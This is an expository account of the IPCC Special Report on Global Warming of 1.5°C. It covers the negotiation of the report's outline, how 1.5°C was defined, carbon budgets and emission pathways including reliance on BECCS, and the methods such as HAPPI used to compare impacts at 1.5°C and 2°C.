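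In Bangkok, governments disagreed about whether the report should compare 1.5°C with 2°C. Tanzania, Chile and Zambia wanted it to deal with 1.5°C and no higher level of warming. Saudi Arabia wanted 2°C or more as a benchmark, and the United Kingdom and many other countries, most of them European, asked for a clear reference to 2°C in the chapter on pathways. St Lucia accepted a comparison but feared that it might draw attention away from the impacts of 1.5°C itself. It persuaded the panel to remove the comparison from the general instructions and include it only under particular topics in the chapters on pathways and impacts. There the authors were to compare 1.5°C with 2°C and, "where warranted by the literature", with higher levels.

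The comparison was useful to countries with different aims. Governments that doubted the stricter limit could hope to learn that the last half degree brought little benefit for a great deal of effort, while small island states could hope for evidence that the survival of their reefs and coasts depended on that half degree. Neither side could know the result, because researchers had hardly begun to study the difference.

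The last dispute was about removing CO2 from the air. The draft from Geneva had referred to "negative emissions", meaning methods that take more greenhouse gas out of the atmosphere than they put in. Krug's committee changed this to "net zero emissions", the point at which removals balance what people still emit. Japan and the Philippines wanted to drop that term too, while Saudi Arabia refused to accept an outline without it. The final text covers mitigation options "including negative emission methodologies". Oil exporters have reason to want such methods on the agenda, because the methods would let the world keep burning some fossil fuel. But the models in the panel's previous assessment had relied heavily on negative emissions to keep warming below 2°C, so a report on 1.5°C could hardly have left them out.

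These disputes affected which subjects the authors had to cover and how much space each received. The governments did not discuss what the authors should find. Because the listed topics were indicative, the authors could give less space to one if the published research was too thin, but under the decision they had to identify such gaps openly.

### Research made to order

Several delegations worried that there was too little research on 1.5°C. In April the Bulletin had attributed the shortage to how hard the limit seemed to meet. Modellers had seen little point in working out how to meet a goal they considered out of reach, and impact researchers usually compared larger differences in warming. In Bangkok the United States questioned whether there were enough peer-reviewed studies to cover every item in the outline.

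Governments had foreseen this in Paris. In decision 10/CP.21, separate from the one that invited the IPCC to write the report, they encouraged scientists to fill the research gaps that the Structured Expert Dialogue had found. They named two in particular: scenarios that would limit warming to below 1.5°C by 2100, and the local and regional impacts associated with those scenarios.

Researchers had little time to produce new studies for the report. When the panel agreed on the outline in October 2016, it expected them to submit their papers to journals by October 2017 and have them accepted by April 2018, a deadline that later moved to mid-May. A team that waited for the outline had a year to design a study, run it and write it up. The chapter authors first met in March 2017, and experts began reviewing the first draft at the end of July, while other researchers were still writing papers that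 the final version might cite.

Some of the new work was organised with the report in mind. Climate modellers set up the HAPPI experiments to compare a world 1.5°C warmer with one 2°C warmer. The panel approved a meeting on emission scenarios and sustainable development for March 2017, which Norway offered to host. One stated aim was to encourage research that could lead to literature for the panel's reports, and many delegates wanted the meeting held early so that its results could inform the 1.5°C report. The Bahamas suggested that doctoral students on IPCC scholarships might work on the impacts of 1.5°C. Researchers could also see from the panel's timetable and outline which studies would be useful and by when.

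Livingston and Rummukainen (2020), in *Taking science by surprise*, used documents and interviews with the report's authors to trace how 1.5°C went from an "unrealistic political target" to a symbol of climate action. They argue that the request made 1.5°C a "boundary object", a term from the sociology of science for something that different groups can work on together while understanding it differently. For instance, a negotiator could treat 1.5°C as a promise to vulnerable countries, and a modeller could treat it as a constraint on their models. In their view, the number acquired its scientific meaning through political negotiation, and the IPCC organised research as well as summarising it.

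Livingston's thesis, which includes an earlier version of the paper, describes the interviews in more detail. She questioned ten authors and review editors between January and July 2018, nine over Skype and one in writing. She asked them where the 1.5°C goal came from, what part the IPCC had played in prompting research on it, and whether the world could stay below it. Five had worked on the pathways chapter and none on the chapter about poverty and inequality. Many people she approached declined, some because they were uneasy discussing unfinished work with an outsider. Those who agreed were generally senior men with long IPCC experience. The panel does not let researchers sit in on author meetings, so she could not check the accounts against what happened there. The interviews are good evidence of how some experienced authors saw the request, but not of how common their views were.

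These accounts also show that many scientists had doubts about 1.5°C, although delegates in Nairobi had been nearly unanimous. During the fifth assessment and the expert dialogue, authors mostly regarded 1.5°C as a distraction from the serious discussion about 2°C, but they did not say so in front of government delegates. The request surprised them. After Paris they came to accept that someone had to do the research, and their earlier doubts began to look like an embarrassing sign of how little attention researchers had paid to politics. The record contains much less evidence of opposition to studying the limit than of doubt that the world could keep within it.

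The demand for new work benefited some disciplines more than others. The report was the first from the IPCC with a clear emphasis on solutions, and it dealt with social change as well as technology and climate, but models based on the natural sciences remained central. This is partly because a modelling group can rerun its existing models with a stricter limit and have results within months, in a form comparable with other groups' results. A study of how a city changed its transport system takes longer and may never mention a temperature. Diana Ürge-Vorsatz, a vice-chair of Working Group III, warned in Bangkok that tying the report to levels of warming could exclude social science that has no direct link to them.

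The haste caused problems for the natural sciences too. The panel's confidence scale depends partly on how much separate lines of evidence agree. If many of the studies on a question appear within two years, from a few groups using related models and the same experimental design, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Other researchers have also had less time to find mistakes. Without the request, however, there would have been few studies of 1.5°C to assess in 2018, and governments would have had to rely on guesses drawn from research on other levels of warming.

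### The independence of the panel

Some critics object that a scientific body gives up part of its independence when it takes a question from politicians. Governments had chosen 1.5°C through a bargain. By asking the IPCC to study only that number, they drew on its reputation, and the resulting report was likely to make the number seem more scientific than it was. Livingston writes that the request cast the panel as the "voice of science" in a debate about the limit, although governments help to scope and approve its reports. She also finds that the request brought policy priorities and timescales into scientific work more directly than before. Researchers who spend two years on 1.5°C have less time for questions they might have thought more important.

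The usual reply, which is broadly right, is that governments set the question and left the answer to the authors. The request was also less unusual than the objection makes it sound. Governments commission every IPCC report and agree on its outline. They commissioned the reports on land and oceans at the same session in Nairobi, and few people think that the authors lost their independence there. Scientists who advise governments nearly always work on questions that someone else finds useful. *Making policy-relevant knowledge in the IPCC Special Report on 1.5 degrees*, Livingston and Rummukainen's study of reviewers' comments on the report, describes the IPCC as keeping "a fine balance between scientific credibility and policy-relevance". A panel that refused all political questions would keep its credibility but lose most of its relevance to policy.

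The outline left the authors freer to reach some conclusions than others. They could find that 1.5°C was hardly better than 2°C, since the outline asked for the "avoided impacts" without saying how large these would be. They could also find that the measures needed for 1.5°C would harm poor people, because the added words about poverty and sustainable development required them to look. They would have found it harder to report that no route to 1.5°C remained, because the outline called their second chapter "Mitigation pathways compatible with 1.5°C", which presumes that such pathways exist, though it also asked about constraints and challenges. They were not asked to consider whether some other limit, such as 1.7°C, would have been a better choice.

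That last restriction does little harm to the panel's independence, because the panel's rules already barred it from recommending a limit. The title of the second chapter is a more serious problem because it encouraged authors to start from the limit and look for ways to meet it. Modellers can nearly always find a way if they assume enough future removal of CO2. The rest of the outline guarded against this by separately covering how fast societies could deploy such methods and what might stop them.

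The records of Nairobi and Bangkok show governments bargaining over subjects, emphasis and vocabulary, but not telling the authors what to conclude. Governments could next affect the content directly during the review of the drafts and at the approval session in 2018. Until then, the authors had a good deal of freedom, even over what 1.5°C meant. The outline's first topic was "Understanding 1.5°C", followed by a short list of things the Paris Agreement had left undefined, including the reference level for measuring warming and whether temperatures could pass the limit for a time and then come back down.

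## What counts as holding warming to 1.5°C, and what it would take

Governments had not agreed in Paris which years count as pre-industrial, how to average the planet's temperature, or how long warming must stay above 1.5°C to count as exceeding the limit. Allen, Dube and colleagues (2018) had to settle these points in *Framing and Context*, the report's opening chapter, before anyone could do the calculations. They noted that most practical decisions about climate do not need such precision, but the report needed to use the same definition of 1.5°C in all its chapters and graphs.

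The definition of warming determines which of several slightly different climates counts as "1.5°C". Under the report's definition, the decade 2006–2015 was 0.63°C below the limit, so shifting the definition by 0.1°C would increase or reduce the remaining warming by about a sixth.

### The baseline and the measure of temperature

The Special Report on 1.5°C uses the 1850–1900 average as its "pre-industrial" baseline, as the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report did. According to the IPCC's answers to common questions, this is the earliest period with near-global observations. But European factories had by then been burning coal for decades, and the world had warmed by between 0 and 0.2°C since 1720–1800. An eighteenth-century baseline would mean that up to 0.2°C more of the 1.5°C had already been used up. The report does not use one because measurements from that century are sparse, the period was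 fairly cool, and researchers are unsure how much of the later warming people caused.

The choice of temperature measure matters about as much. Weather stations on land record air temperature, while most long records at sea give the temperature of surface water. The panel has traditionally blended the two, but climate modellers usually use air temperature everywhere, which shows more warming. In the models that Allen and colleagues consulted, air temperature with complete coverage rose 0.99°C by 2006–2015, while a blend with the same gaps as the real observations rose 0.86°C.

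The Special Report on 1.5°C defined warming by the blended measure and averaged four peer-reviewed datasets, which gave 0.87°C for that decade. Two other datasets, which had no peer-reviewed publication, gave 0.82°C and 0.98°C.

The report does not use this definition throughout. *Special Report*, the web edition of the Summary for Policymakers (Allen, Babiker and colleagues, 2018), measures past warming by the blend but uses air temperature to compare the effects of 1.5°C and 2°C. The main carbon budgets also use air temperature. The authors disclosed this, partly in footnotes, and used air temperature because the models behind these results produce it. But a reader who combines the report's figure for past warming with its main carbon budget is mixing two measures.

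### Thirty years instead of one

Global temperature varies from year to year, mostly because of the Pacific cycle of El Niño and La Niña. The Special Report on 1.5°C therefore defined warming at any date as the average over the 30 years centred on it, after removing natural fluctuations. For a recent date, half of those years lie in the future, so the authors assumed that the current trend would continue. They estimated that human activity had warmed the world by about 1.0°C in 2017, with a likely range of 0.8°C to 1.2°C. Warming was increasing by about 0.2°C a decade, and at that rate it would reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052.

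If a single hot year could breach the limit, governments would have to stop warming much sooner. Allen and colleagues cite a calculation that warming, on their definition, would have to be held to 1.31°C for any given year to have less than a one in 20 chance of passing 1.5°C.

An average of the most recent 30 years would err in the other direction. It needs no guess about the future, but it describes the climate of about 15 years ago. Warming in 2017 was 0.15°C to 0.35°C higher than the average for 1988–2017, so a government relying on that average would learn that the world had passed the limit long after it happened. With the centred average, too, nobody can confirm the date of crossing until years later. But it prevents false comfort when a large volcanic eruption cools the planet for a year or two, because such cooling doesn't change warming as the report defines it.

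### The required odds

Researchers do not know exactly how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, so any course of emissions could lead to a range of temperatures. Defining a 1.5°C pathway therefore means choosing an acceptable chance of keeping to the limit. Allen and colleagues counted a pathway if most methods gave it between a one-in-two and a two-in-three chance, so the world could follow one exactly and still have up to an even chance of ending up warmer than 1.5°C.

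The Summary for Policymakers applies a stricter standard to 2°C. The 2°C pathways it uses for comparison have at least a 66% chance of keeping warming below 2°C. Part of the difference between the two sets of pathways therefore comes from their different odds, and requiring the same odds for 1.5°C would have widened the gap.

Rogelj, Shindell and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigation Pathways Compatible with 1.5°C in the Context of Sustainable Development*, the report's second chapter, found no pathway with more than a 66% chance of staying below 1.5°C for the whole century. The IPCC uses "likely" for probabilities of at least 66%. If governments had agreed in Paris that warming should likely remain below 1.5°C throughout the century, the modellers would have had almost no pathways that met that limit.

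### Whether warming may pass 1.5°C and come back

The last choice was how to treat overshoot, a period in which warming exceeds the limit before returning below it. The Paris Agreement does not mention overshoot. The authors decided to count a pathway with overshoot only if warming returns to 1.5°C by about 2100.

This choice affected what the report could contain more than any other. Rogelj and colleagues had 90 pathways that met the definition. Only nine had a 50% to 66% chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C all century. Another 44 had a somewhat better than even chance of temporarily exceeding the limit, generally by less than 0.1°C. The remaining 37 had a better than 67% chance of exceeding it, generally by 0.1°C to 0.4°C.

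The second chapter covers all 90 pathways, but the headline figures in the Summary for Policymakers come from the 53 with "no or limited overshoot", which exceed 1.5°C by less than 0.1°C, if at all. This was a compromise. Excluding every pathway with overshoot would have left only a tenth of them, while accepting any amount of overshoot would have given very different futures the same label, because some damage, such as the loss of certain ecosystems, does not reverse when temperatures fall.

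### The carbon budget as a worked example

CO2 stays in the air for so long that the warming it causes depends mainly on the total amount people have emitted, and much less on when they emitted it. Each level of warming therefore corresponds to a rough total. The carbon budget is what remains of that total, the net amount of CO2 that people can still emit while keeping a stated chance of staying within the limit. Once the budget is used up, net CO2 emissions must be zero.

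In the Summary for Policymakers, Allen and colleagues give four budgets for 1.5°C, all counted from the start of 2018. The world was then emitting 42 billion tonnes (Gt) of CO2 a year, plus or minus 3 Gt. The last column below shows each budget divided by 42.

| Measure of past warming | Chance of staying within 1.5°C | Budget from 2018 (Gt CO2) | Years at 42 Gt a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air temperature everywhere | 50% | 580 | 13.8 |
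| Air temperature everywhere | 66% | 420 | 10.0 |
| Air over land, water at sea | 50% | 770 | 18.3 |
| Air over land, water at sea | 66% | 570 | 13.6 |

At a 50% chance, changing the measure of past warming adds 190 Gt to the remaining budget, or four and a half years of emissions. At 66% it adds 150 Gt, about three and a half years. The strictest and loosest combinations differ by more than eight years of emissions, although every row describes the same atmosphere.

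The two middle figures, 580 and 570 Gt, are almost equal. A government that used the blended measure and wanted a 66% chance would therefore have nearly the same budget as one that used air temperature and accepted a 50% chance. A budget quoted without its measure and odds is incomplete, because changing either can shift it by several years of the world's emissions.

The years in the table assume constant emissions followed by a sudden stop. A gradual decline allows more time. If emissions start at *E* a year and fall in a straight line to zero over *T* years, the total is half of *E* times *T*. Setting that equal to the budget *B* gives *T* = 2*B*/*E*, or about 28 years for 580 Gt and 20 years for 420 Gt. Rogelj and colleagues give about 30 and 20. Each year of delay at full emissions takes *E* out of the budget, which shortens *T* by two years. Allen and colleagues also give a figure of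 about two years in the opening chapter.

Scientific uncertainty affects the budgets at least as much as the choice of definitions does. Uncertainty about how the climate responds to CO2 and other gases could shift them by 400 Gt in either direction, which alone means the 420 Gt budget could be nearly spent already or almost twice as large. Uncertainty about past warming could shift the budgets by another 250 Gt either way, and so could future cuts in methane and other non-CO2 emissions. Thawing permafrost and wetlands might reduce them by up to 100 Gt this century. Better methods had also raised the panel's own estimate by about 300 Gt, or seven years of emissions, since its fifth assessment. The budget is still useful because every version implies that net CO2 emissions have to reach zero and that waiting makes the later decline steeper.

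### How modellers build a pathway

A carbon budget gives only a total, so the report relies on pathways to describe how people would stay within it. Nearly all of these pathways come from integrated assessment models, which are computer models that combine the economy, the energy system, land use and the climate in one set of equations.

A modelling team starts with assumptions about population, economic growth, diets, technology and the cost of each way of cutting emissions. Many teams take these from shared storylines about how societies might develop, to make their results comparable. The team then imposes a climate goal, usually by putting a price on emissions. As the price rises, the model replaces coal power with cheaper low-carbon sources, adds forests or reduces demand, typically in whatever combination costs least over the period. The result is a path for emissions up to 2100, along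 with the power stations, fuels and land use that produce it.

Rogelj and colleagues collected such results from many teams and ran each through MAGICC, a simplified climate model that gives the probability of different temperatures. They sorted the pathways by those probabilities and checked the results against a second simple model, FAIR. The two models agreed well on how the pathways ranked by warming, but less well on how warm each would be. The boundary between limited and higher overshoot is therefore less exact than the categories imply.

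The models minimise the cost of cutting emissions, but mostly leave out the damage that warming does. A 1.5°C pathway looks expensive next to a 2°C one partly because its main advantage, avoiding more of that damage, is mostly not counted. Studies of single sectors also find more room to cut emissions from industry, buildings and transport by 2030 than some of the global models use.

Modelling teams submitted pathways from the studies they had done, so the collection is not a random sample of possible futures. Runs that failed to meet the goal produced no pathway to submit. In most studies, models could not produce a 1.5°C pathway for a world of poverty, high inequality and little international cooperation. If half the pathways share a feature, that partly reflects modellers' choices and does not mean the feature has a 50% probability.

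Rogelj and colleagues distinguish between what is consistent with 1.5°C and what 1.5°C requires. A feature that appears in every pathway is consistent with the limit, but it can be called a requirement only after someone has looked for a pathway without it and failed to find one.

### The cuts for 1.5°C and for 2°C

The best-known numbers in the report come from comparing the two groups of pathways. The ranges in brackets cover the middle half of the pathways in each group.

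| | 1.5°C with no or limited overshoot | 2°C with at least a 66% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Net CO2 emissions in 2030, compared with 2010 | About 45% lower (40–60%) | About 25% lower (10–30%) |
| Year of net zero CO2 | Around 2050 (2045–2055) | Around 2070 (2065–2080) |
| Industrial CO2 emissions in 2050, compared with 2010 | 65–90% lower | 50–80% lower |
| Low-emission share of energy for transport in 2050 | 35–65% | 25–45% |

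The 1.5°C and 2°C pathways involve the same kinds of change, but the changes happen about 20 years sooner in the 1.5°C pathways. Emissions of methane and other non-CO2 gases hardly differ, because the models already cut them nearly as far as they can for 2°C. Almost all the extra cuts are therefore in CO2. The cost of avoiding the last and most expensive tonne is three to four times higher for 1.5°C, but total investment in energy is only about 12% higher. Much of the money goes into replacing an energy system that would need investment anyway. The Special Report on 1.5°C does not assess the total cost to the economy, for lack of studies.

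These results also provide the emissions level for 1.5°C that paragraph 17 of the Paris decision had left open. Half of the pathways with no or limited overshoot have greenhouse gas emissions equivalent to 25 to 30 Gt of CO2 in 2030. The pledges governments had made would lead to 52 to 58 Gt, roughly double.

### Four illustrative pathways

The IPCC's *Global warming of 1.5°C* (2018) sets out the main features of four pathways, labelled P1 to P4, side by side to show how differently the world could stay near the limit.

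In P1, people use much less energy while living standards rise, especially in poorer countries, because buildings, vehicles and appliances become far more efficient. Forests are the only means of removing CO2 in this pathway. P2 describes a cooperative world with healthier diets, careful land use and modest CO2 removal. P3 continues historical patterns, and emissions fall mostly because people change how they produce energy and goods. In P4, economies keep growing with high energy use, people travel widely and eat a lot of meat, and the world later relies on technology to remove the CO2 from the air.

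That technology is mainly bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS). Farmers grow plants, which absorb CO2, and power stations burn them, capture the CO2 from the smoke and pump it underground. In principle this produces energy and lowers the amount of CO2 in the air.

| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CO2 emissions in 2030, compared with 2010 | −58% | −47% | −41% | +4% |
| Energy demand in 2050, compared with 2010 | −32% | +2% | +21% | +44% |
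| CO2 removed by BECCS up to 2100 (Gt) | 0 | 151 | 414 | 1,191 |
| Land for energy crops in 2050 (million km²) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.8 | 7.2 |
| Overshoot | None or limited | None or limited | None or limited | Higher |

Emissions in P4 are still slightly above their 2010 level in 2030. The pathway makes up for this by removing nearly 1,200 Gt of CO2, about 28 years of emissions at the 2018 rate, and by planting energy crops on an area almost the size of Australia. It qualifies as a 1.5°C pathway because temperatures come back down by 2100. The Special Report on 1.5°C cautions that the four pathways illustrate different strategies and are not central estimates or requirements.

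### Removal that exists mostly in models

P4 is an extreme case, but all the pathways with no or limited overshoot remove CO2 from the air, between about 100 and 1,000 Gt over the century. Some of this removal offsets emissions that nobody yet knows how to eliminate. In most of the pathways, it also brings temperatures back down after a peak. When the report came out, people had planted many forests but built almost no BECCS.

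Silke Beck and Martin Mahony criticised this practice in 2017, after it had shaped the 2°C pathways in the panel's fifth assessment. They argued that the panel, by presenting such pathways as options, had helped make a speculative technique look available and politically legitimate. Governments could then accept a strict limit while postponing the cuts needed to meet it.

This criticism has force because economic models usually discount the future, so a cost in 2070 counts for much less than the same cost today. If a modeller assumes that BECCS will be available in 2070 at a certain price, the cheapest solution is often to emit more carbon dioxide now and remove it later. The model leaves out the risk that BECCS never becomes available, unless the modeller adds it. The model's result for how fast emissions have to fall can therefore depend on a guess about technology.

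Rogelj and colleagues cite Beck and Mahony and accept part of their argument. They write that the choices made in scenarios may influence which futures people see as possible or desirable, and so which ones come about. They also call large-scale carbon dioxide removal "unproven" and reliance on it a "major risk". In the Summary for Policymakers, Allen and colleagues compare the models with separate research on what is practicable, which put the potential of BECCS at up to 5 Gt of CO2 a year and that of new forests at up to 3.6 Gt. In some pathways, BECCS alone removes 8 Gt a year by 2050.

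Other replies defend the pathways themselves. The pathways show what would follow if removal worked at a given cost, and a reader who doubts that condition can disregard the result. Teams had also begun to test what happens without large-scale removal, and P1 is one of the resulting pathways. Leaving the removal-heavy pathways out of the report would have hidden how much of the research depended on them.

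These replies are more convincing for the headline figures than for P4. The 45% cut and the net-zero date of 2050 come from pathways with limited overshoot, where carbon removal mostly supplements fast cuts. P4 depends on a rate of removal that is out of reach according to the report's own assessment, yet it appears beside P1 in the same figure as one of four ways to 1.5°C. A delegate who looked only at the figure could easily mistake P4 for the comfortable option.

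Modellers have since tightened their checks. Riahi, Clarke and colleagues screened pathways for near-term plausibility in *Mitigation benchmarks from the 2025 community update of global emissions pathways*. They checked nuclear, wind and solar capacity in 2030 and the amount of removed CO2 stored underground in 2030, 2035 and 2040, and applied a "prudent limit" for geological storage. These checks can exclude a pathway that needs more storage sites than anyone could build in time, but they don't test whether governments would pay to fill those sites.

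### The answer on feasibility

In the opening chapter, Allen and colleagues wrote that there was "no single answer" to whether the world could still hold warming to 1.5°C. They divided feasibility into six dimensions: geophysical, environmental, technological, economic, socio-cultural and institutional.

The report comes close to a plain answer only on geophysical feasibility. Past emissions alone would probably not raise warming to 1.5°C. If all human emissions had stopped at once, further warming would likely have been less than 0.5°C, so holding warming to 1.5°C was still physically possible.

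The evidence on the other dimensions is mixed. Solar power, wind power and batteries had improved a great deal in a few years. Individual sectors and countries had changed as fast in the past as the pathways require, though the authors found no precedent for changes on such a scale. But the pledges for 2030 would lead to warming above 1.5°C even if governments made very steep cuts afterwards. Reversing an overshoot of 0.2°C or more might require removing carbon dioxide faster than people can.

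There was a good reason not to give a yes-or-no answer on whether warming could be held to 1.5°C. Whether a society can close its coal plants in 15 years depends partly on whether it decides to, and the report was supposed to inform that decision. A forecast that governments would fail could have contributed to that failure. Declining to answer also avoided a quarrel with the governments that had to approve the summary, and it can easily look like evasion.

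The refusal did leave room for a misunderstanding. The 50% or 66% attached to a pathway is the chance that warming stays within the limit if the world follows that pathway. The authors never estimated the chance that the world will follow it, which is probably what most people would mean by "feasible". Readers who mistook the 50% or 66% for that chance came away too hopeful.

### Warming, budget and overshoot by 2026

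The 2018 budgets have shrunk quickly because emissions have stayed near 42 Gt a year, for a total of about 336 Gt from 2018 to the end of 2025. That leaves about 244 Gt of the 580 Gt budget and 84 Gt of the 420 Gt budget. At that rate, the smaller budget would run out at the end of 2027. The panel's sixth assessment set the budget at 500 Gt from the start of 2020, or 400 Gt for a 67% chance, according to Gieseke and Meinshausen's *Carbon Budget*. Six years of emissions since then leave about 250 Gt of the 500 Gt budget, almost the same as what remains of the 580 Gt budget.

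Newer estimates are lower. In November 2025 the Global Carbon Project, a research network that tallies emissions every year, put the remaining budget for an even chance at 170 Gt from the start of 2026, about four years of emissions.

Warming has also been faster than the 0.2°C a decade given in the 2018 report. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2024*, a yearly update led by Piers Forster, put human-caused warming at 1.36°C in 2024 and its rate at 0.27°C a decade. At that rate, it would reach 1.5°C around 2030, the earliest date in the report's range. According to the World Meteorological Organization, 2024 was about 1.55°C warmer than 1850–1900, and 2025 about 1.44°C. The 2024 figure did not breach the limit under the report's definition, though it would have under a one-year definition.

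Overshoot was once one option among several but is now the expected course. Even in the most ambitious group of pathways in the sixth assessment, warming reaches 1.5°C by the early 2030s and peaks at about 1.6°C around the middle of the century. In its *Emissions Gap Report 2025*, the UN Environment Programme found that rapid cuts starting immediately could keep the overshoot to about 0.3°C, with a 66% chance, and bring warming back to 1.5°C by 2100. In an annex to the UK government's *Global consequences of climate overshoot pathways*, a pathway without overshoot appears only as a "counterfactual" for comparison. According to the annex, the peak would be higher if the climate proves more sensitive than expected, and methane from thawing permafrost would increase the amount of CO2 people have to remove.

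That amount can be estimated roughly from the sixth assessment's budgets for 1.5°C and 2°C, which are 850 Gt apart, or about 170 Gt for each tenth of a degree. Undoing an overshoot of 0.3°C would then mean removing about 500 Gt more than people emit, if the climate cools as readily as it warmed. Researchers do not know whether it would. BECCS and new forests, both at the upper end of their potential in the 2018 report, would together remove 8.6 Gt a year. At that rate, removing the 500 Gt would take about 60 years, and further removal would be needed to offset any remaining emissions.

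## How impacts at 1.5°C and 2°C were compared

The outline agreed in Bangkok required the report's authors to compare 1.5°C with 2°C on particular topics. Hoegh-Guldberg, Jacob and colleagues (2019), who wrote the third chapter, therefore looked for differential impacts, meaning differences in climate effects between the two levels of warming. The usual research tools were poorly suited to this comparison.

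### Why half a degree is hard to study

In many places, one summer differs from the next by more than half a degree. In a given region, a simulated decade in a 2°C world can therefore be cooler by chance than one in a 1.5°C world.

Climate models also differ in how much warming they project for a given amount of greenhouse gas. Mitchell, AchutaRao and colleagues (2017), in *Half a degree additional warming, prognosis and projected impacts (HAPPI)*, give the example of RCP2.6, the lowest of the four emission scenarios in the panel's fifth assessment. The models' likely range for that scenario at the end of the century includes both 1.5°C and 2°C of warming above pre-industrial levels. Comparing two scenarios would therefore mostly have shown differences between models.

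Existing experiments started from emissions and calculated the resulting temperature. Governments had asked about a particular temperature, whatever emissions led to it, so researchers had to start from the temperature instead. They also had to decide whether "a 1.5°C world" meant one passing through that level, one that had stayed there for a few decades, or one that had settled there for thousands of years. The choice makes little difference to heatwaves but a very large difference to sea level. Most of the available evidence described a world passing through 1.5°C.

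Estimating impacts adds more uncertainty. To project harvests, researchers feed the output of a climate model into a crop model, and most of the uncertainty in the projections comes from differences among crop models.

### Using simulations that already existed

The most common method was time sampling. Researchers take simulations run for other purposes, find the years when each one passes 1.5°C and 2°C, and compare the weather in the two periods. Repeating this at many levels of warming gives a curve relating, for example, the hottest day of the year in southern Europe to global temperature. Hoegh-Guldberg and colleagues relied on such curves for most of their findings about the climate itself.

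The method draws on a huge number of existing simulations in which the ocean and atmosphere influence each other, as they do in reality. But one model may reach 1.5°C in 2030 and another in 2050, when the ozone hole has recovered further, changing winds over the Southern Hemisphere. Each simulation also stays near a given temperature only briefly, leaving few years for estimating how often rare events occur.

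Pattern scaling is a statistical method for estimating regional change from global warming. If the hottest days in a region warm by *a* degrees for each degree of global warming, half a degree of global warming adds 0.5 × *a* degrees. The method needs little computation and can fill gaps where nobody has run a suitable simulation. In this simple form, however, it assumes that regional change is proportional to global warming, so it cannot reveal a physical threshold between 1.5°C and 2°C.

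### The HAPPI experiments

Mitchell and colleagues designed HAPPI to get around both problems. Modelling centres simulate the decade from 2006 to 2015 under its real conditions, then as if the world were 1.5°C warmer than in 1861–1880, and then as if it were 2°C warmer. Each centre runs each of the three versions 50 to 100 times with slightly different starting weather, which yields 500 to 1,000 simulated years per version.

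The number of repeated simulations matters for rare events. A heatwave that strikes once a century on average will probably not appear in a single 20-year simulation, but 1,000 simulated years should contain about ten, give or take three. If another half degree of warming doubles the odds, 1,000 years of the warmer climate should contain about 20, and the difference begins to stand out from chance.

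To make so many runs feasible, the centres simulate only the atmosphere and land, and prescribe sea surface temperatures. For the 1.5°C version, they take the temperatures observed in 2006–2015 and add the average ocean warming in 23 existing models under RCP2.6. Global warming in that scenario happens to average 1.55°C at the end of the century. No scenario averaged 2°C, so Mitchell and colleagues combined RCP2.6 with the next higher scenario, RCP4.5, in proportions of 41% and 59%. This gives 2.05°C, exactly half a degree warmer than the 1.5°C version.

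In both the 1.5°C and 2°C simulations, natural influences on the climate stay at their 2006–2015 values, and air pollution particles, ozone and land use do not differ between the two. This isolates the effect of greenhouse warming, but a real 2°C world might well have different farmland and dirtier or cleaner air than a 1.5°C world.

HAPPI is good at measuring changes in extreme weather. It cannot show how the ocean would react to the atmosphere, and its ten-year runs with a prescribed ocean cannot be used to estimate changes in sea level or ice sheets. Every run also includes the El Niño and La Niña events of one particular decade. Mitchell and colleagues planned a second set of experiments to test some of these choices, including one that uses each of the 23 ocean patterns separately. The centres also had to trade detail against sample size. The finest model, with a grid of 25 kilometres,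 was due to supply 150 simulated years per set of experiments, while one of the coarsest was due to supply 30,000.

### The last half degree as evidence

Past warming also allowed a rough comparison. The world warmed by about half a degree between 1960–1979 and 1991–2010, and a 2017 study by Schleussner and colleagues, which Hoegh-Guldberg and colleagues cite, compared the weather of the two periods. On a quarter of the world's land, the hottest day of the year had become more than 1°C hotter and the coldest night at least 2.5°C warmer. Heavy rain had also become measurably more intense.

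This evidence does not depend on a model of the future, so it is a valuable check on projections. It shows that half a degree of warming is enough to notice. But the next half degree starts from a warmer world, where ecosystems and ice may respond differently, and a change that begins only above 1°C would not appear in past observations.

For temperature extremes and dry spells, time sampling and HAPPI agree well. The two methods are not fully independent, because HAPPI takes its ocean warming from the same family of models, but the observed changes are in the same direction. Confidence is high that hot extremes differ between 1.5°C and 2°C almost everywhere on land. For rainfall, the models agree less, and confidence is mostly medium.

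### The main differences

The table below gives the report's main comparisons. The coral figure for 2°C and the fisheries figures come from the Summary for Policymakers, and the rest come from Hoegh-Guldberg and colleagues. Ranges in brackets show the uncertainty of each estimate.

| Impact | At 1.5°C | At 2°C | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs lost | 70–90% | More than 99% | Very high |
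| Arctic summers almost free of sea ice | About one in 100 years | At least one in 10 years | Medium |
| Sea-level rise by 2100, from 1986–2005 | 0.26–0.77 m | 0.35–0.93 m | Medium |
| People facing a severe heatwave at least every five years | 13.8% | 36.9% | Medium |
| Insect species losing over half their range | 6% (1–18%) | 18% (6–35%) | Medium |
| Plant species losing over half their range | 8% (4–15%) | 16% (9–28%) | Medium |
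| Vertebrate species losing over half their range | 4% (2–9%) | 8% (4–16%) | Medium |
| Fall in the yearly marine fish catch, in one model | About 1.5 million tonnes | More than 3 million tonnes | Medium |

The heatwave figures come from a modelling study by Dosio and colleagues (2018). It found that about 1.7 billion fewer people would be exposed to heatwaves at 1.5°C than at 2°C, and that 420 million fewer would frequently face the stronger "extreme" heatwaves.

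Exposure can rise this steeply because a small rise in average temperature greatly increases how often temperatures cross a high threshold. Suppose temperatures in a tropical country follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5°C, and anything more than two standard deviations above the mean counts as extreme. Temperatures are then extreme 2.3% of the time. If the curve shifts up by half a degree, they exceed the same threshold 16% of the time, seven times as often. In a country with a standard deviation of 1.5°C, the same shift only doubles the frequency, to about 5%. This is why the number of unusually hot days increases most in the tropics, although the hottest days warm most at middle latitudes, by up to 3°C at 1.5°C of global warming.

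The result also depends heavily on what counts as a heatwave. Scientific American's *What's in a Half a Degree?* describes another study from the report, which counted heatwaves with a 5% chance of occurring in any year. About half of the world's population would be exposed at 1.5°C and more than 70% at 2°C. Exposure rises by a factor of about 1.4 in that study, compared with 2.7 in the one by Dosio and colleagues.

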